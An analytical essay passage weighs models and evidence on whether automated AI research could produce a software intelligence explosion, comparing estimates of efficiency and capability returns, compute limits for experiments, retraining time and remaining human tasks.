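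With these median values, the doubling time in their formula falls to just under 10 days over the first three months, then lengthens again. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. That equals slightly more than three years of recent AI progress from all sources, and most of it comes from the eightfold jump at the start. Across all their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do.

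### Tadepalli's two conditions

Jones's law adds up research labour as though enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

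If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on the tasks that AI can do. The most that total research can grow, compared with people working alone, is then

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a lack of work on others. When σ is 0, extra work can't make up for the lack at all, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI automation. With that value, research can grow at most about 6-fold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

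If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the company has too little AI labour. Total research can never exceed human labour plus AI labour. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 more, AI can increase its research by at most 10%, even if it learns to do every task. Capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. In the long run, the lower one determines how fast progress accelerates.

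Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the continuous growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold), by that of research staff at leading companies, 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability returns. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given how working hours are distributed across task lengths in METR's timed tasks, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

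He then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

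### What the efficiency estimates imply

In this model, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated effort, eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). The table applies this to the low, central and high estimates of efficiency returns, assuming capability isn't the limit.

| Efficiency returns | Growth rate after one doubling of research | Growth rate after ten doublings |
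|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.68 times the original | 0.02 times the original |
| 1.07 | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.52 | 2.9 times | 38,000 times |

The interval therefore includes progress that almost stops, progress that would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth, and an explosion that would run into physical limits long before the tenth doubling. At the central estimate, a thousandfold increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by only 60%. Cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would remove the acceleration.

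Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combined four estimates of that rate, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running models. Used alone, this estimate would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The estimates from studies of training compute for language models and image recognition would give 1.15 and 1.07, and the fourth would give 0.10.

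The fourth estimate comes from retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. These experiments accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depended on scale. In a software intelligence explosion, researchers would have a fixed stock of chips, so they would miss whatever part of the gains comes from moving to larger scales.

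The raw prices AI companies charge would be a poor substitute for these studies. Genewein and colleagues cite one analysis in which the price of reaching a given test score fell about 13-fold a year. That rate would put efficiency returns at about 3, but the price decline also reflects better chips and competition between companies.

Growth in research effort is also uncertain. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If the whole sector's work produces the efficiency gains, the returns would be above 4. The growth rates also come from different periods, which Tadepalli acknowledges as a weakness.

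### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting experiment compute as a research input would raise the growth of past inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, which would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

Whether AI labour could make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, more labour can keep research growing even if compute is fixed. At 0, labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers without extra chips would add nothing. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from data on AI companies. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and about zero when they considered experiments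 at the scale of the leading models. Their estimates therefore suggest that AI labour could make up for scarce compute only if progress doesn't rely on the largest experiments.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why limited compute for experiments might not prevent the feedback from sustaining itself. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check each design for mistakes and stop unpromising experiments early. The main counterargument is that small experiments become less informative as the leading models grow. If the best model were several generations beyond today's, researchers might learn little about how to improve it from tests on a model the size of GPT-3.

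Interviews with AI researchers suggest that limited compute would slow progress but not stop it. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress with 900 times as much research labour and the same compute. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, with a mean of 5. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their own work by 40%. All of these answers are guesses, because none of the researchers has worked under such conditions.

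Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's recent gains to compute spending that is growing even faster. METR's evidence against that explanation doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve if compute stopped growing.

### Time to retrain each model

Training a leading model takes months, which limits how soon it can help build its successor. Eth and Davidson expect companies to spend some of their efficiency gains on shorter training runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could make a run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. They therefore think retraining time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

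Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. The results hardly changed, and the chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one stayed at nearly 60%. But the test assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs, so the result is less reassuring than it seems. If the time needed for each generation has a minimum, progress could still speed up a great deal before settling into fast exponential growth.

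Companies could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better instructions and tools or a short period of extra training. Nobody has shown that such methods can sustain rapid progress for long.

### Tasks that stay human

Eth and Davidson begin their analysis when AI can do all AI research, while AI in Tadepalli's model never quite reaches full automation. Even partial automation helps, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI did 95% of the tasks, researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

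Current AI systems do much less than that on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI's models succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's figures, its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. These results contradict Tadepalli's assumption that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon.

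However, his estimate depends on how fast horizons grow, not on their exact length. If his other inputs are right, capability returns stay above 1 as long as the horizon doubles in less than about 15 months. In OpenAI's internal records, the five-month doubling time at 50% success is easily fast enough, but a rough extrapolation at 80% success suggests that the horizon would take nearly two years to double. The condition is therefore met if research can tolerate frequent failures, but not if each step has to be reliable.

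Past improvements have sometimes been abrupt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, points out that models went from making mistakes in four-digit addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks the same could happen in AI research because, like mathematics, it rewards persistence and has many findable results that people have overlooked. Mathematical proofs are easier to check than most research decisions, though, and they don't require training runs.

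AI might also become better than any human at some research tasks, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Tadepalli counts this only as greater efficiency, so his model may underestimate how much a few exceptionally good AI researchers could achieve.

### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress without a runaway explosion, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to Noahpinion's summary, he relies on the short tasks in OpenAI's records, diminishing returns, the growing need for compute and money, and the lack of visible acceleration at the time.

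If the strength of the loop means r for fully automated research, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that range implies that software efficiency improves by only 9% to 19% a year. Of the estimates above, only the one that excludes gains from scale is that low. The studies of particular fields give 0.8 or more, and Tadepalli's 95% interval starts at 0.45.

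The estimate better describes a loop in which AI does only part of the research. Suppose that total research labour is the sum of human and AI labour. If AI supplies a tenth of the total, a 1% improvement in its efficiency raises the total by only 0.1%, so the feedback is a tenth as strong as it would be with full automation. If r is 1.07 and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, AI supplies about 9% to 19% of research labour. Researchers would then be about 10% to 23% more productive with AI than without it.

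METR's later findings at Anthropic imply a larger contribution, with AI making research labour as a whole about 2.4 times as productive and so supplying 58% of it. The loop would then be about 1.6 times too weak to sustain itself, and the gap would close as AI took over more of the work. If r is 0.80, as it would be after counting compute for experiments, the loop is about 2.1 times too weak today and would still fall short if AI did all the research.
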